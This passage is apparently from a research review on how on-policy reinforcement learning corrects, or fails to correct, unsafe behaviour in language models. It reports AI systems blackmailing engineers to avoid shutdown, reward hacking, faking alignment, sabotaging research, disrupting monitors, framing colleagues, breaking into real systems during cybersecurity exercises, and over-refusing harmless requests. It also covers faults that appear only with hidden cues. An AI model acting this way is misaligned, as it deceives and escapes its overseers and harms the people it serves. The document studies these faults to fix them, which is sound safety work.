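When all the rewards in a group are equal, only the KL penalty and the entropy bonus still act on the policy. Let their weights be λ_KL and λ_H. Among a set of equally rewarded unsafe answers, the policy that maximises what remains of the objective is

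$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{a},\qquad a=\frac{\lambda_{KL}}{\lambda_{KL}+\lambda_H}$$

where π_ref is the reference policy. Because *a* is below 1, common answers lose probability and rare ones gain it. Chen and colleagues set both weights to 1, so *a* is one half, which has the same effect on these answers as doubling the temperature. If three unsafe answers start with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, they end with about 70%, 22% and 7%. The policy has become less predictable but no safer.

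The theorem assumes that the policy can reach only unsafe answers. If the example also included a safe answer with a probability of one in a million, the bonus would raise that probability to about one in 1,350 under the same formula. But a real policy has a vast number of other rare answers, many of them unsafe or incoherent, and the bonus raises their probabilities too.

The strength of the entropy bonus may also have contributed. Jin and colleagues saw entropy climb continuously at a weight of 0.002, 500 times smaller than the weight Chen and colleagues used, although Chen and colleagues' runs also had an equally weighted KL penalty that opposed the bonus. None of Chen and colleagues' ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) removed the bonus, so its share of the effect is unknown.

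### What plain GRPO achieved

The main comparison used two Qwen3 models and two smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak measured how often each model gave harmful answers to harmful requests. A fourth benchmark, XSTest, measured *over-refusal*, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses because they look dangerous. The reported "average safety error" is the mean of all four.

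On Qwen3-4B, this average was 22.6% at the start, 24.9% after plain GRPO and 1.7% after Beacon, Chen and colleagues' full method. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, plain GRPO lowered the average from 39.1% to 16.1%, and Beacon lowered it to 6.3%. The next table lists harmful answers, averaged over the three benchmarks, and over-refusal separately.

| Model | Harmful answers: start | Plain GRPO | Beacon | Over-refusal: start | Plain GRPO | Beacon |
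|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8% | 33.0% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0% | 20.0% | 2.1% | 0.4% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 57.9% | 30.8% | 21.5% | 1.2% | 6.4% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.0% | 13.0% | 8.2% | 0.4% | 25.6% | 0.4% |

Plain GRPO helped the DeepSeek models most. They started with roughly equal numbers of safe and harmful answers, the balance that makes groups containing both kinds most likely if prompts are similar. The 8B model improved, but it also ended up refusing a quarter of the harmless requests.

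The worse average on Qwen3-4B comes entirely from StrongREJECT, where harmful answers rose from 8.3% to 32.0%. Harmful answers fell by 6 to 9 points on the other two benchmarks. A lack of safe samples can't easily explain the rise, since the model already handled 92% of the StrongREJECT requests safely. A lack of training signal should leave good behaviour unchanged, so something else in the run must have damaged it. On Qwen3-8B, the same method slightly improved the StrongREJECT score.

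### What the reference answers added

Beacon makes four changes to GRPO:

- **Reference answers.** On every harmful prompt, the policy also trains to imitate a safe answer, including its reasoning.
- **Filtering.** The trainer pairs the best rollout in each group with the worst, the second best with the second worst, and so on. It then discards the pair with the smallest difference in advantage.
- **Separate rewards.** On harmless prompts, the reward depends on usefulness and honesty as well as safety.
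- **A KL penalty on harmless prompts**, which keeps the policy close to its original behaviour there.

Only the reference answers give the policy a safe answer it didn't sample. The ablations on Qwen3-8B help separate the effect of the reference answers from the rest.

| Version | Average safety error | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 15.5% | 2.0% |
| Filtering only | 5.2% | 10.2% |
| Filtering and reference answers | 2.4% | 14.4% |
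| All changes except reference answers | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| All changes except filtering | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| All four changes | 1.9% | 1.2% |

Adding the reference answers last lowers the error by 2.8 points, about a fifth of the total improvement over plain GRPO, so most of the improvement on this model didn't require outside answers. Filtering appears to matter more, although it can't create a signal in a group whose answers all score the same. Part of filtering's apparent benefit may come from the reward, because Beacon uses continuous scores from a reward model, whereas the first GRPO experiments used a yes-or-no label.

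The table also contains an inconsistency. An over-refusal rate of 14.4% would by itself make the four-benchmark average at least 3.6%, but the paper gives 2.4% for that version. The full method's average does include over-refusal, so the averages may not all be calculated the same way.

Simpler remedies worked less well. Supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO ended with an average error of 12.5%. Three published variants of GRPO that address vanishing advantages (NGRPO, GDPO and MDP-GRPO) ended between 16.1% and 16.5%, no better than plain GRPO. Restoring a non-zero advantage is evidently not enough if the update still doesn't point towards a safe answer.

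### Prompting a model for its own refusals

Beacon's reference answers come from an earlier method, *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026), which generates them with the model itself. *ThinkSafe* puts an instruction before each harmful prompt, telling the model that the request is harmful and it should refuse. A separate safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3, discards any answers that are still unsafe. The model then learns by supervised fine-tuning to give the remaining answers without the instruction. This is a form of the context distillation described in the previous section.

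The method lowered the average safety error of Qwen3-8B from 19.6% to 4.5% and slightly raised its reasoning scores. It worked less well on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, where the error fell only from 50.2% to 42.2%.

Lee and colleagues also tried filtering without the instruction. They sampled five ordinary answers to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. Qwen3-8B then finished at 21.3%, slightly worse than it started. If a model answers a prompt safely 20% of the time, this rule keeps the prompt only about once in 3,000 tries, compared with 59% of the time for a prompt it answers safely nine times in ten. The training data therefore consisted mostly of requests the model already refused. If the rule had required only one safe answer, it would have kept the first prompt about two-thirds of the time, so the instruction is probably less necessary than this experiment suggests.

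A lemma in the same paper shows how small a correction can be when measured by KL divergence. Let *p* be the model's probability of a safe answer. Among all policies that give only safe answers, the closest to the original is the one that keeps the original's safe answers in their existing proportions, and its distance is

$$\text{KL}=-\log p$$

The distance is 0.69 when half of the answers are safe and 13.8 when one in a million is. It grows about twentyfold between those cases, while the number of samples needed to find a safe answer grows 500,000-fold.

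Answers from another model can be a poor substitute. When Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on refusals from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, its reasoning score fell by 22.6 percentage points. This agrees with the evidence from mathematics that badly matched demonstrations can damage a policy.

On Qwen3-0.6B, they compared their method with two kinds of on-policy training:

| Method | Average safety error | Time, including data generation |
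|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 48.2% | – |
| GRPO | 37.0% | 21.3 hours |
| ThinkSafe | 29.7% | 3.1 hours |
| On-policy self-distillation | 28.9% | 37.2 hours |

In *on-policy self-distillation*, the policy answers the plain prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model processes the same answer with the refusal instruction in its prompt. Training moves the policy's next-token probabilities towards the copy's. An unsafe answer still provides a correction at every token, because the instructed copy assigns higher probability to different words. The policy can therefore become safer without sampling a safe answer, even though it trains only on its own answers. The limit applies to learning from a reward for each sampled answer, not to on-policy training in general.

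This works only if some instruction gets the model to produce a good answer. Lee and colleagues warn that base models without earlier safety training may lack the knowledge the method relies on.

### Graded scores in RLHF

In RLHF, graded scores rarely tie, so one answer in a group usually scores highest even when all of them are harmful. Suppose all eight answers in a group comply with a dangerous request. Seven score 0.10, and one that leaves out an important detail scores 0.15. GRPO gives that answer an advantage of +2.65 and each of the others −0.38. It would give the same advantages if the eighth answer were a refusal that scored 1. The group still produces an update, but that update doesn't depend on whether the best answer is acceptable.

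As with partial credit, this is likely to lead to safety only if the score keeps rising all the way from compliance to refusal.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that in RLHF, if a reward model's scores hardly vary over the starting policy's answers, policy gradient is slow to raise both the score and the true quality of the answers. A more accurate reward model can therefore train the policy more slowly than a less accurate one, because accuracy usually measures how often the model ranks two answers correctly and ignores how far apart it scores them.

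A policy might give one harmful answer 70% of the time, a slightly less harmful one nearly 30% of the time, and a refusal once in a million times. Suppose two reward models rank these answers identically, but the first scores them 0, 0.01 and 1, and the second 0, 0.5 and 1. The standard deviation of the scores is about 0.005 for the first and 0.23 for the second, so training starts much faster with the second. GRPO removes this difference in scale by dividing by the standard deviation, but this also magnifies any noise in nearly equal scores.

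How well a reward model works can also depend on the policy being trained. A reward model that separates refusals sharply from compliance but scores all compliant answers alike gives a strong signal to a policy that refuses half the time, and almost none to a policy that refuses one time in a million.

Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) provide evidence in *Beyond SFT* that on-policy training with graded scores can work for safety. They trained models on the prompts from STAR-1, a set of 1,000 safety examples. Some models were trained to imitate the STAR-1 answers, and others were trained by reinforcement learning with scores from a reward model. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses harmful requests.

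| Model | AIR-Bench: start | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 26% | 59% | 66% |
| Qwen3-8B | 40% | 51% | 58% |

Reinforcement learning also did slightly better on the other safety benchmark and kept most reasoning scores at or above their starting level. Jia and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning generalises better than imitation, but their results depend on which demonstrations the model imitates. Two other sets did much worse than STAR-1, and they did not include ThinkSafe's self-written answers in the comparison.

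They also observed the opposite of unsafe diversification. They gave each model the same passages of reasoning about unsafe prompts and measured its uncertainty at words such as "wait" and "alternatively". Average entropy fell from 0.24 before training to 0.09 after reinforcement learning. On mathematics problems, it fell only from 3.12 to 3.00. So reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model's treatment of harmful requests more varied.

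### A short warm-up

RLHF also usually follows a stage of supervised fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues found this stage the most promising remedy they explored for vanishing gradients. A relatively small number of supervised fine-tuning steps on as few as 1% of the prompts could be enough.

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a similarly small warm-up for safety. Before reinforcement learning, the policy learned to imitate safe reasoning and refusals that a stronger model had written for 100 harmful prompts. They compared the average training reward with and without the warm-up, using the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

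| Training step | With warm-up | Without warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| 60 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.72 |

The warm-up gave training a large head start, but the policy without it also improved steadily, so in this case imitation sped up learning that was already possible. The comparison covers one small model and measures training reward rather than performance on new requests.

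The warm-up alone raised the average safety score from 31.0% to 72.5% on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but only from 44.0% to 49.7% on the 7-billion-parameter one. Reinforcement learning then raised the larger model's score to 92.8%. In Sun, Liu and colleagues' tests, ordinary GRPO with a single safety reward also raised the share of safe answers to direct StrongREJECT requests, from 33% to 94% on the smaller model and from 52% to 92% on the larger one.

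SAVeR² also drops the easiest tenth of its prompts and samples mainly those of average difficulty for the model. When the researchers chose prompts at random instead, training did not converge. SAVeR²'s selection favours prompts that produce varied rewards, but it gives little weight to the requests premise 2 concerns, those that a model almost never refuses.

### How rare safe answers are in practice

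Premise 2 is that a misaligned policy almost never samples aligned answers on the prompts where it is misaligned. Average refusal rates don't support this. Lee and colleagues tested seven models, which before training gave safe answers to between 33% and 74% of harmful requests, averaged over three benchmarks. The lowest rate on any one benchmark was 18%, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B on StrongREJECT. If that rate applied to every prompt, about 79% of groups of eight answers would contain at least one safe answer.

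An average refusal rate can hide prompts that the model never refuses, though. The benchmarks used one answer per request, so a model that refuses each request half the time gets the same score as one that always refuses half of the requests and never refuses the rest. Chen and colleagues' all-unsafe groups suggest that real models partly resemble the second. Premise 2 may well hold for some requests, but eight samples are too few to show it. A developer would need hundreds or thousands of answers to each difficult prompt.

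Most of these models had also had some safety training before reasoning training weakened it. A fairer test of premise 2 would use models that never had any. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) used a version of OpenAI's o3-mini trained without safety data. This "helpful-only" model still refused requests in some domains, so a model can refuse some requests without safety training.

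Wang and colleagues rewarded a safety-trained and a helpful-only version of o3-mini for giving incorrect advice or writing insecure code, then tested whether they became malicious in unrelated conversations. The helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned. When they instead fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o on written examples of bad advice, earlier safety training made no meaningful difference. The researchers suggest that the starting model matters more in on-policy training because it determines which answers training can reinforce. The evidence is indirect because the two experiments used different models.

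Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, found a similar effect with GRPO. In one of their settings, a simulated therapy client rewards replies that please it, and some clients are most easily pleased by encouragement of harmful habits such as drug use. Two 7-billion-parameter base models learned to exploit these clients, while safety-trained models of the same size showed little or no such behaviour. On-policy training reinforces only replies that the model samples, and here that limit protected the safety-trained models' good behaviour from a bad reward.

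But the protection wasn't reliable. Eshuijs and colleagues measured how much more harmful a model's replies were to the easily exploited clients than to the others. Three of the Qwen models showed no difference at the start, yet the one with 4 billion parameters ended with a larger difference than the two smaller models. In two other settings, larger models became more exploitative than smaller ones, the reverse of the pattern in therapy. The rewards were graded, so a policy could move towards harm through replies only slightly worse than its usual ones. On-policy learning may therefore still reach a behaviour, good or bad, that doesn't appear in a modest sample taken before training.

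## Misbehaviour that the training prompts never bring out

When all eight answers in a group are unsafe, the trainer can at least see that something is wrong. If a fault never appears in training, the rewards look the same as they would for a model without it. Whether training corrects the fault then depends on transfer from the answers the policy does sample.

### Missing occasions and rare faults

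A fault can be absent from training because it is rare on every prompt, or because the training prompts never create the situation that triggers it.

Suppose a policy gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 times, whatever the prompt. A run of 10,000 rollouts has a 90% chance of containing no harmful answer, but a million uses will produce about ten. The trainer would need about 300,000 rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A clean run of 10,000 is weak evidence of safety, since it is compatible with up to about 300 harmful answers in a million uses.

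Suppose another policy gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, but only on a kind of prompt that makes up one in 10,000 uses. Users again see about ten harmful answers per million. If the training set has no such prompts, sampling more answers will never reveal the fault. Once the trainer adds them, 57% of groups of eight answers to these prompts will contain a harmful one, and GRPO can start penalising it immediately.

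Real incidents can look like the second case. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises, after a misconfiguration left the exercises connected to the internet. A scan of about 481 million transcripts, including tests and reinforcement learning runs, found only seven runs of this kind. But when the company built a simulated exercise with similar features, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. None of the company's pre-release tests had included both mixed evidence about whether the environment was real and a task with no permitted solution.

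At a rate of 80%, about 83% of groups of eight would contain both harmful and harmless attempts, so a trainer who knew of the situation would have plenty of examples to train on. It's less certain that the training would carry over to real systems, because in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that their environment was a simulation.

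### Chat training and agentic tasks

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), a paper by Anthropic and Redwood Research, reports the clearest case of a fault that the training prompts did not bring out. The blogger thezvi quotes its abstract and discusses the results in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*.

MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on some of Anthropic's real coding tasks, and it learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to be aligned and try to sabotage research, none of which training had rewarded. This spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct is called *emergent misalignment*.

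The researchers next tried to correct the model with RLHF on ordinary chat prompts. Afterwards it behaved well in chat-like tests but remained misaligned on *agentic* tasks, in which a model uses software tools to act instead of only answering a person. A developer who tested the model only in chat would have concluded that the correction had worked. Three remedies were each effective: making the RLHF prompts more diverse, preventing the cheating, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable.

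The result shows that on-policy training can correct the behaviour it samples while leaving related behaviour in place. On-policy training could still correct the agentic misconduct, since RLHF worked once the prompts covered more situations.

In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), working at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the first part of the experiment with openly available models and DAPO. Their models learned to cheat in most settings, but the wider misalignment was inconsistent. The next table gives the share of misaligned answers for some of the runs. In the "documents" runs, the model learned about the exploits from synthetic texts before reinforcement learning. In the "documents and hints" runs, the training prompts also described the exploits.

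| Model and source of information | Average of six tests | Open-ended questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-7B, documents, run 1 | 12.8% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
| Olmo-7B, documents, run 2 | 10.0% | 3.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
| Olmo-32B, documents, run 1 | 6.3% | 2.1% | 9.0% | 25.0% |
| Olmo-7B, documents and hints, run 2 | 14.8% | 4.4% | 3.0% | 71.0% |
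| GPT-OSS-20B, documents and hints, run 2 | 2.3% | 0.0% | 14.0% | 0.0% |

The 14.8% is the highest average in any run, and a single test accounts for about four-fifths of it. The same model gave misaligned answers to fewer than one in 20 open-ended questions. GPT-OSS-20B gave no misaligned answers to those questions but disrupted its monitor in 14% of cases. A trainer who used only open-ended questions to correct GPT-OSS-20B would have had almost nothing to penalise. Golechha and colleagues don't report an RLHF stage, so their work supports the finding that misalignment varies by situation but doesn't test whether chat training leaves agentic misconduct behind.

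In the replication, the sampling limit may also have protected the two GPT-OSS models. Both learned to cheat when the training prompts described the exploits, but not when they had only read about the exploits in documents. Reading the documents had mostly not made models more likely to try the exploits, so these two may have tried them too rarely for training to reinforce them.

### Why correction can stop early

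Correction can succeed on chat prompts and fall short elsewhere. Suppose a policy misbehaves half the time on both chat and agentic prompts, and training on chat alone lowers the chat rate to 0.1%. The log-odds of misbehaving on chat prompts have then fallen by 6.9. How much the agentic rate improves depends on how much of this change carries over to agentic prompts.

| Share of the change that carries over | Misbehaviour on agentic prompts |
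|---|---|
| All | 0.1% |
| Half | 3.1% |
| One-tenth | 33% |
| None | 50% |

Once the rate of misbehaviour on chat prompts falls to 0.1%, more training on chat doesn't help much. Fewer than 1% of groups of eight responses contain any misbehaviour, so the correction nearly stops, even if the fault is still common on other prompts.

Anthropic found a gap of this kind in its own safety training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. They considered three explanations: the safety training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, other training had encouraged it, or the safety training had not covered situations like these. They concluded that the third was largely responsible, because nearly all of the safety data was chat without tools.

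They think a model in an unfamiliar situation falls back on what it learned in pretraining, which includes many stories about dangerous AI. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Misbehaviour also fell during further reinforcement learning on harmlessness, even in a model given none of their special data, which is evidence against the idea that the safety training was rewarding misbehaviour.

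Kutasov and colleagues then made a small change to the reinforcement learning prompts, keeping the users' harmful requests but adding descriptions of software tools and more varied system prompts. The model never needed the tools, and a human user was always present, so the new prompts were still very different from the tests. Even so, performance on the tests improved faster than with the simple chat prompts alone. Kutasov and colleagues call the reduction in misbehaviour substantial in the post's introduction, but call the improvement small but significant in the results section. Either way, on-policy training corrected some misconduct in situations it never sampled, and a superficial change to the prompts strengthened this transfer.

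### Faults that appear only with a cue

Some faults depend on a detail of the prompt that a trainer would have no reason to include. *Conditional misalignment* reports several experiments that created such faults by fine-tuning models on mixtures of good and bad data. In one, a fifth of the data for GPT-4o was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

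A second mixture combined ordinary helpful answers with insecure code. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. The rate was 22.3% on the same questions when a system prompt asked it to format its answer as a Python string.

In the most relevant test of correction, GPT-4o was trained entirely on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good chat behaviour. The final models gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding cue, about ten times the rate without it. The number of questions and samples implies roughly ten misaligned answers out of 2,400 with the cue and one without it, so the exact ratio is uncertain. After training on a mixture with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 25% of the time with the cue. Good chat examples without the cue therefore seem to have removed most of the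 fault, but not all. At a rate of 0.41%, a million uses with the cue would still produce about 4,100 misaligned answers.

The paper also examines whether training on a model's own answers makes a hidden fault less likely to form. Its version of on-policy training is supervised fine-tuning on those answers, with no reward or penalties.

GPT-4.1 trained this way still gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time under the exact system prompt used in training, which asked for wrong answers to trivia questions. When it was trained on Qwen3-32B's answers instead, the rate was about 22%. In another test, with a longer system prompt, training on its own answers substantially helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. In a finer comparison, the less likely the training answers were under the model being trained, the more conditional misalignment they caused.

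These results suggest that on-policy data often causes less unintended harm, probably because it requires smaller changes to the model. But they concern how hidden faults form, and don't show that on-policy training removes existing ones. Because the results differ between models, a developer couldn't rely on on-policy training to prevent these faults either.

### Which lessons carry over

Training prompts can't cover every situation, so a developer needs corrections that carry over to situations outside training. Kutasov and colleagues compared how several kinds of training data affected Claude Sonnet 4 in three fictional tests of whether it would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They used supervised fine-tuning for most of these experiments because it was quicker, but report similar effects from reinforcement learning on the same prompts with suitable rewards.

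| Training data | Amount | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in dilemmas like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with explicit reasoning about values | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set with such reasoning | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The second row resembles one round of on-policy training with a yes-or-no reward. A language model judged the answers, and the researchers kept about 10,000 in which the AI resisted temptation. Misbehaviour fell by only a third, although the dilemmas closely resembled the tests. For the third row, the researchers generated answers with an added instruction about honesty, openness and respect for rules, then removed it before training, much as ThinkSafe did with its refusal instruction. The AI made the right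 choice in both sets of answers, but it explained why more often in the third row's set.

This is a problem for rewards that depend only on what a model does. Such a reward gives the same score to a model that ignores an opportunity for blackmail and to one that considers it and explains why it would be wrong. On-policy training would then reinforce whichever response was more common, even if the other would transfer better. A trainer could reward the explanation too, but the model might learn to write convincing explanations without acting on them elsewhere.

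The advice data gives the strongest evidence of broad transfer. In these conversations the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so it never has to resist temptation itself. Yet a small amount of this data reduced misbehaviour by the same amount as a dataset 28 times larger that was modelled on the tests. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude rewrote each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, and without this step misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

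Training on dilemmas like the tests produced much narrower improvements, lowering misbehaviour on the tests but not on separate automated audits. Anthropic used such dilemmas in training Claude Sonnet 4.5, which hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the tests. In situations far from its training, however, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such dilemmas. So when a developer adds training prompts that target a discovered fault, the test that revealed it may stop being useful for detecting related faults.

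In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Like a warm start, training on these texts can change which answers are available for on-policy training to reward.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide further evidence of transfer in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents develop training methods against ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the faults on a benchmark the agents had not used and in longer behavioural audits. But each fault already had public benchmarks, so the results are evidence that a correction can spread across examples of a known fault, and weaker evidence about faults nobody has thought to measure.

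Anthropic also traced part of the Mythos 5 incident to *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is already doing. Adding more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test not used in training. However, Anthropic found examples of it in its training runs, so the rollouts did contain some of this behaviour.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less optimistic. Writing for Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey says that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement rather than an experiment, but it comes from the same company as "Teaching Claude Why", seven months later. The two are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found their best data by trying many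 variants, and most of the obvious ones transferred poorly.

### The dispute over quick realignment

Several researchers, including Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, have reported that a small amount of aligned data is enough to reverse emergent misalignment everywhere. If true, this would make hidden faults much less worrying. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested how robust the reversal is by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again.

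Misalignment fell sharply after only 40 safe examples, and the model stayed aligned when the risky training resumed, which looked even better than the earlier results. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the second round of risky training made the model misaligned again, so its apparent resistance had come at least partly from a superficial difference between the datasets.

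The paper is less clear about whether realignment was quick. Its abstract says that rapid realignment largely disappears once length is controlled, but a caption in the results still describes realignment soon after the change. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the correction didn't last than that it was slow. It also covers only one model and only supervised fine-tuning. On-policy training could have a similar problem if its reward model favoured longer answers, because the policy might then improve its score by changing its style without correcting the fault.

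Rao and colleagues also tried StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, and found little sign of misalignment. The misalignment mainly appeared as harmful answers to innocent questions, so a trainer who tested only with harmful requests would have missed it.

### A second sampler that looks for bad answers

More varied prompts don't fix a fault that is rare on every prompt. As training succeeds, such a fault also becomes harder to find, because each penalty leaves fewer bad answers to sample. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes RePULSe, which trains a second language model to find those answers.

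The second model aims at a distribution that favours answers with low rewards:

$$\sigma(y)\propto\pi_\theta(y)\,e^{-\kappa r(y)}$$

Here κ sets how strongly it favours them. The formula has the same form as the best policy under a KL penalty, except that the sign of the reward is reversed. Each training step has four parts:

1. The policy writes answers, and an ordinary policy gradient update raises their expected reward.
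2. The second model writes its own answers to the same prompts.
3. Importance weights correct for the difference between what the second model wrote and the target distribution σ.
4. An extra update lowers the policy's probability of those answers, while further training moves the second model closer to the target.

For example, suppose a harmful answer has a probability of one in 100,000 and a reward of −10, and all other answers have a reward of 0. With κ = 1, the target multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by about 22,000, which raises its probability to 18%. A second sampler that matched the target exactly would produce the harmful answer at least once in about 80% of groups of eight. In a tabular policy, the exact policy gradient lowers the harmful answer's logit by 0.0001 per unit of time. The extra update, with a weight of 1, lowers it by a further 0.18 per unit of time, about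 1,800 times as much.

Despite this advantage, the push still depends on how rare the harmful answer is, because the target changes with the policy. Once the answer's probability has fallen to one in ten million, the target gives it only 0.2%. The extra push is still about 2,200 times as strong as the ordinary one, but both are again proportional to how often the policy gives the answer.

Zhao, Li and colleagues first tested RePULSe on DistilGPT2, a very small model, with one prompt and answers of at most two tokens. This let them calculate the total probability of offensive answers exactly instead of estimating it from samples. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced that probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

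They then trained two chat models, with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, on 20,000 ordinary and adversarial prompts. They counted an answer as bad if a reward model scored it below a low threshold. RePULSe achieved a better balance between average reward and the rate of bad answers, although for the smaller model the advantage appeared only where bad answers were already rare. It also seemed to make the models more resistant to an automated attack that adds misleading text to a prompt, but that test used only ten prompts. Because RePULSe's second model doubles the amount of sampling, RePULSe made half as many policy updates as the other methods in these comparisons.

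A control supports the explanation. When the policy itself supplied the answers for the extra update, bad answers became scarce again as training went on, and this version did worse than the full method. Zhao, Li and colleagues also tried a target that included only answers below a reward threshold, which performed worse than graded scores. They suspect that the second model can learn nothing from this target when none of its samples qualifies, whereas graded scores always direct it towards the worst answers available. If so, sparse rewards hinder the search for bad answers just as they hinder the search for good ones.

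The method's main weakness is that the second model may get too little signal to learn how to find the fault if the original model almost never misbehaves. Zhao, Li and colleagues expect this to be a greater problem with well-trained models. They tested no models close to the size of current frontier models. The reward model must also give the bad answer a low score, so the second model would not learn to produce deceptions that score highly. A capable version of the second model would be dangerous if someone stole or released it, because its purpose is to produce harmful answers.

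RePULSe searches for bad answers to prompts the trainer already has. *Red-teaming*, in which people or models search for prompts that cause misbehaviour, can find prompts missing from training. Zhao, Li and colleagues suggest running RePULSe's second sampler on the prompts that red-teaming finds.
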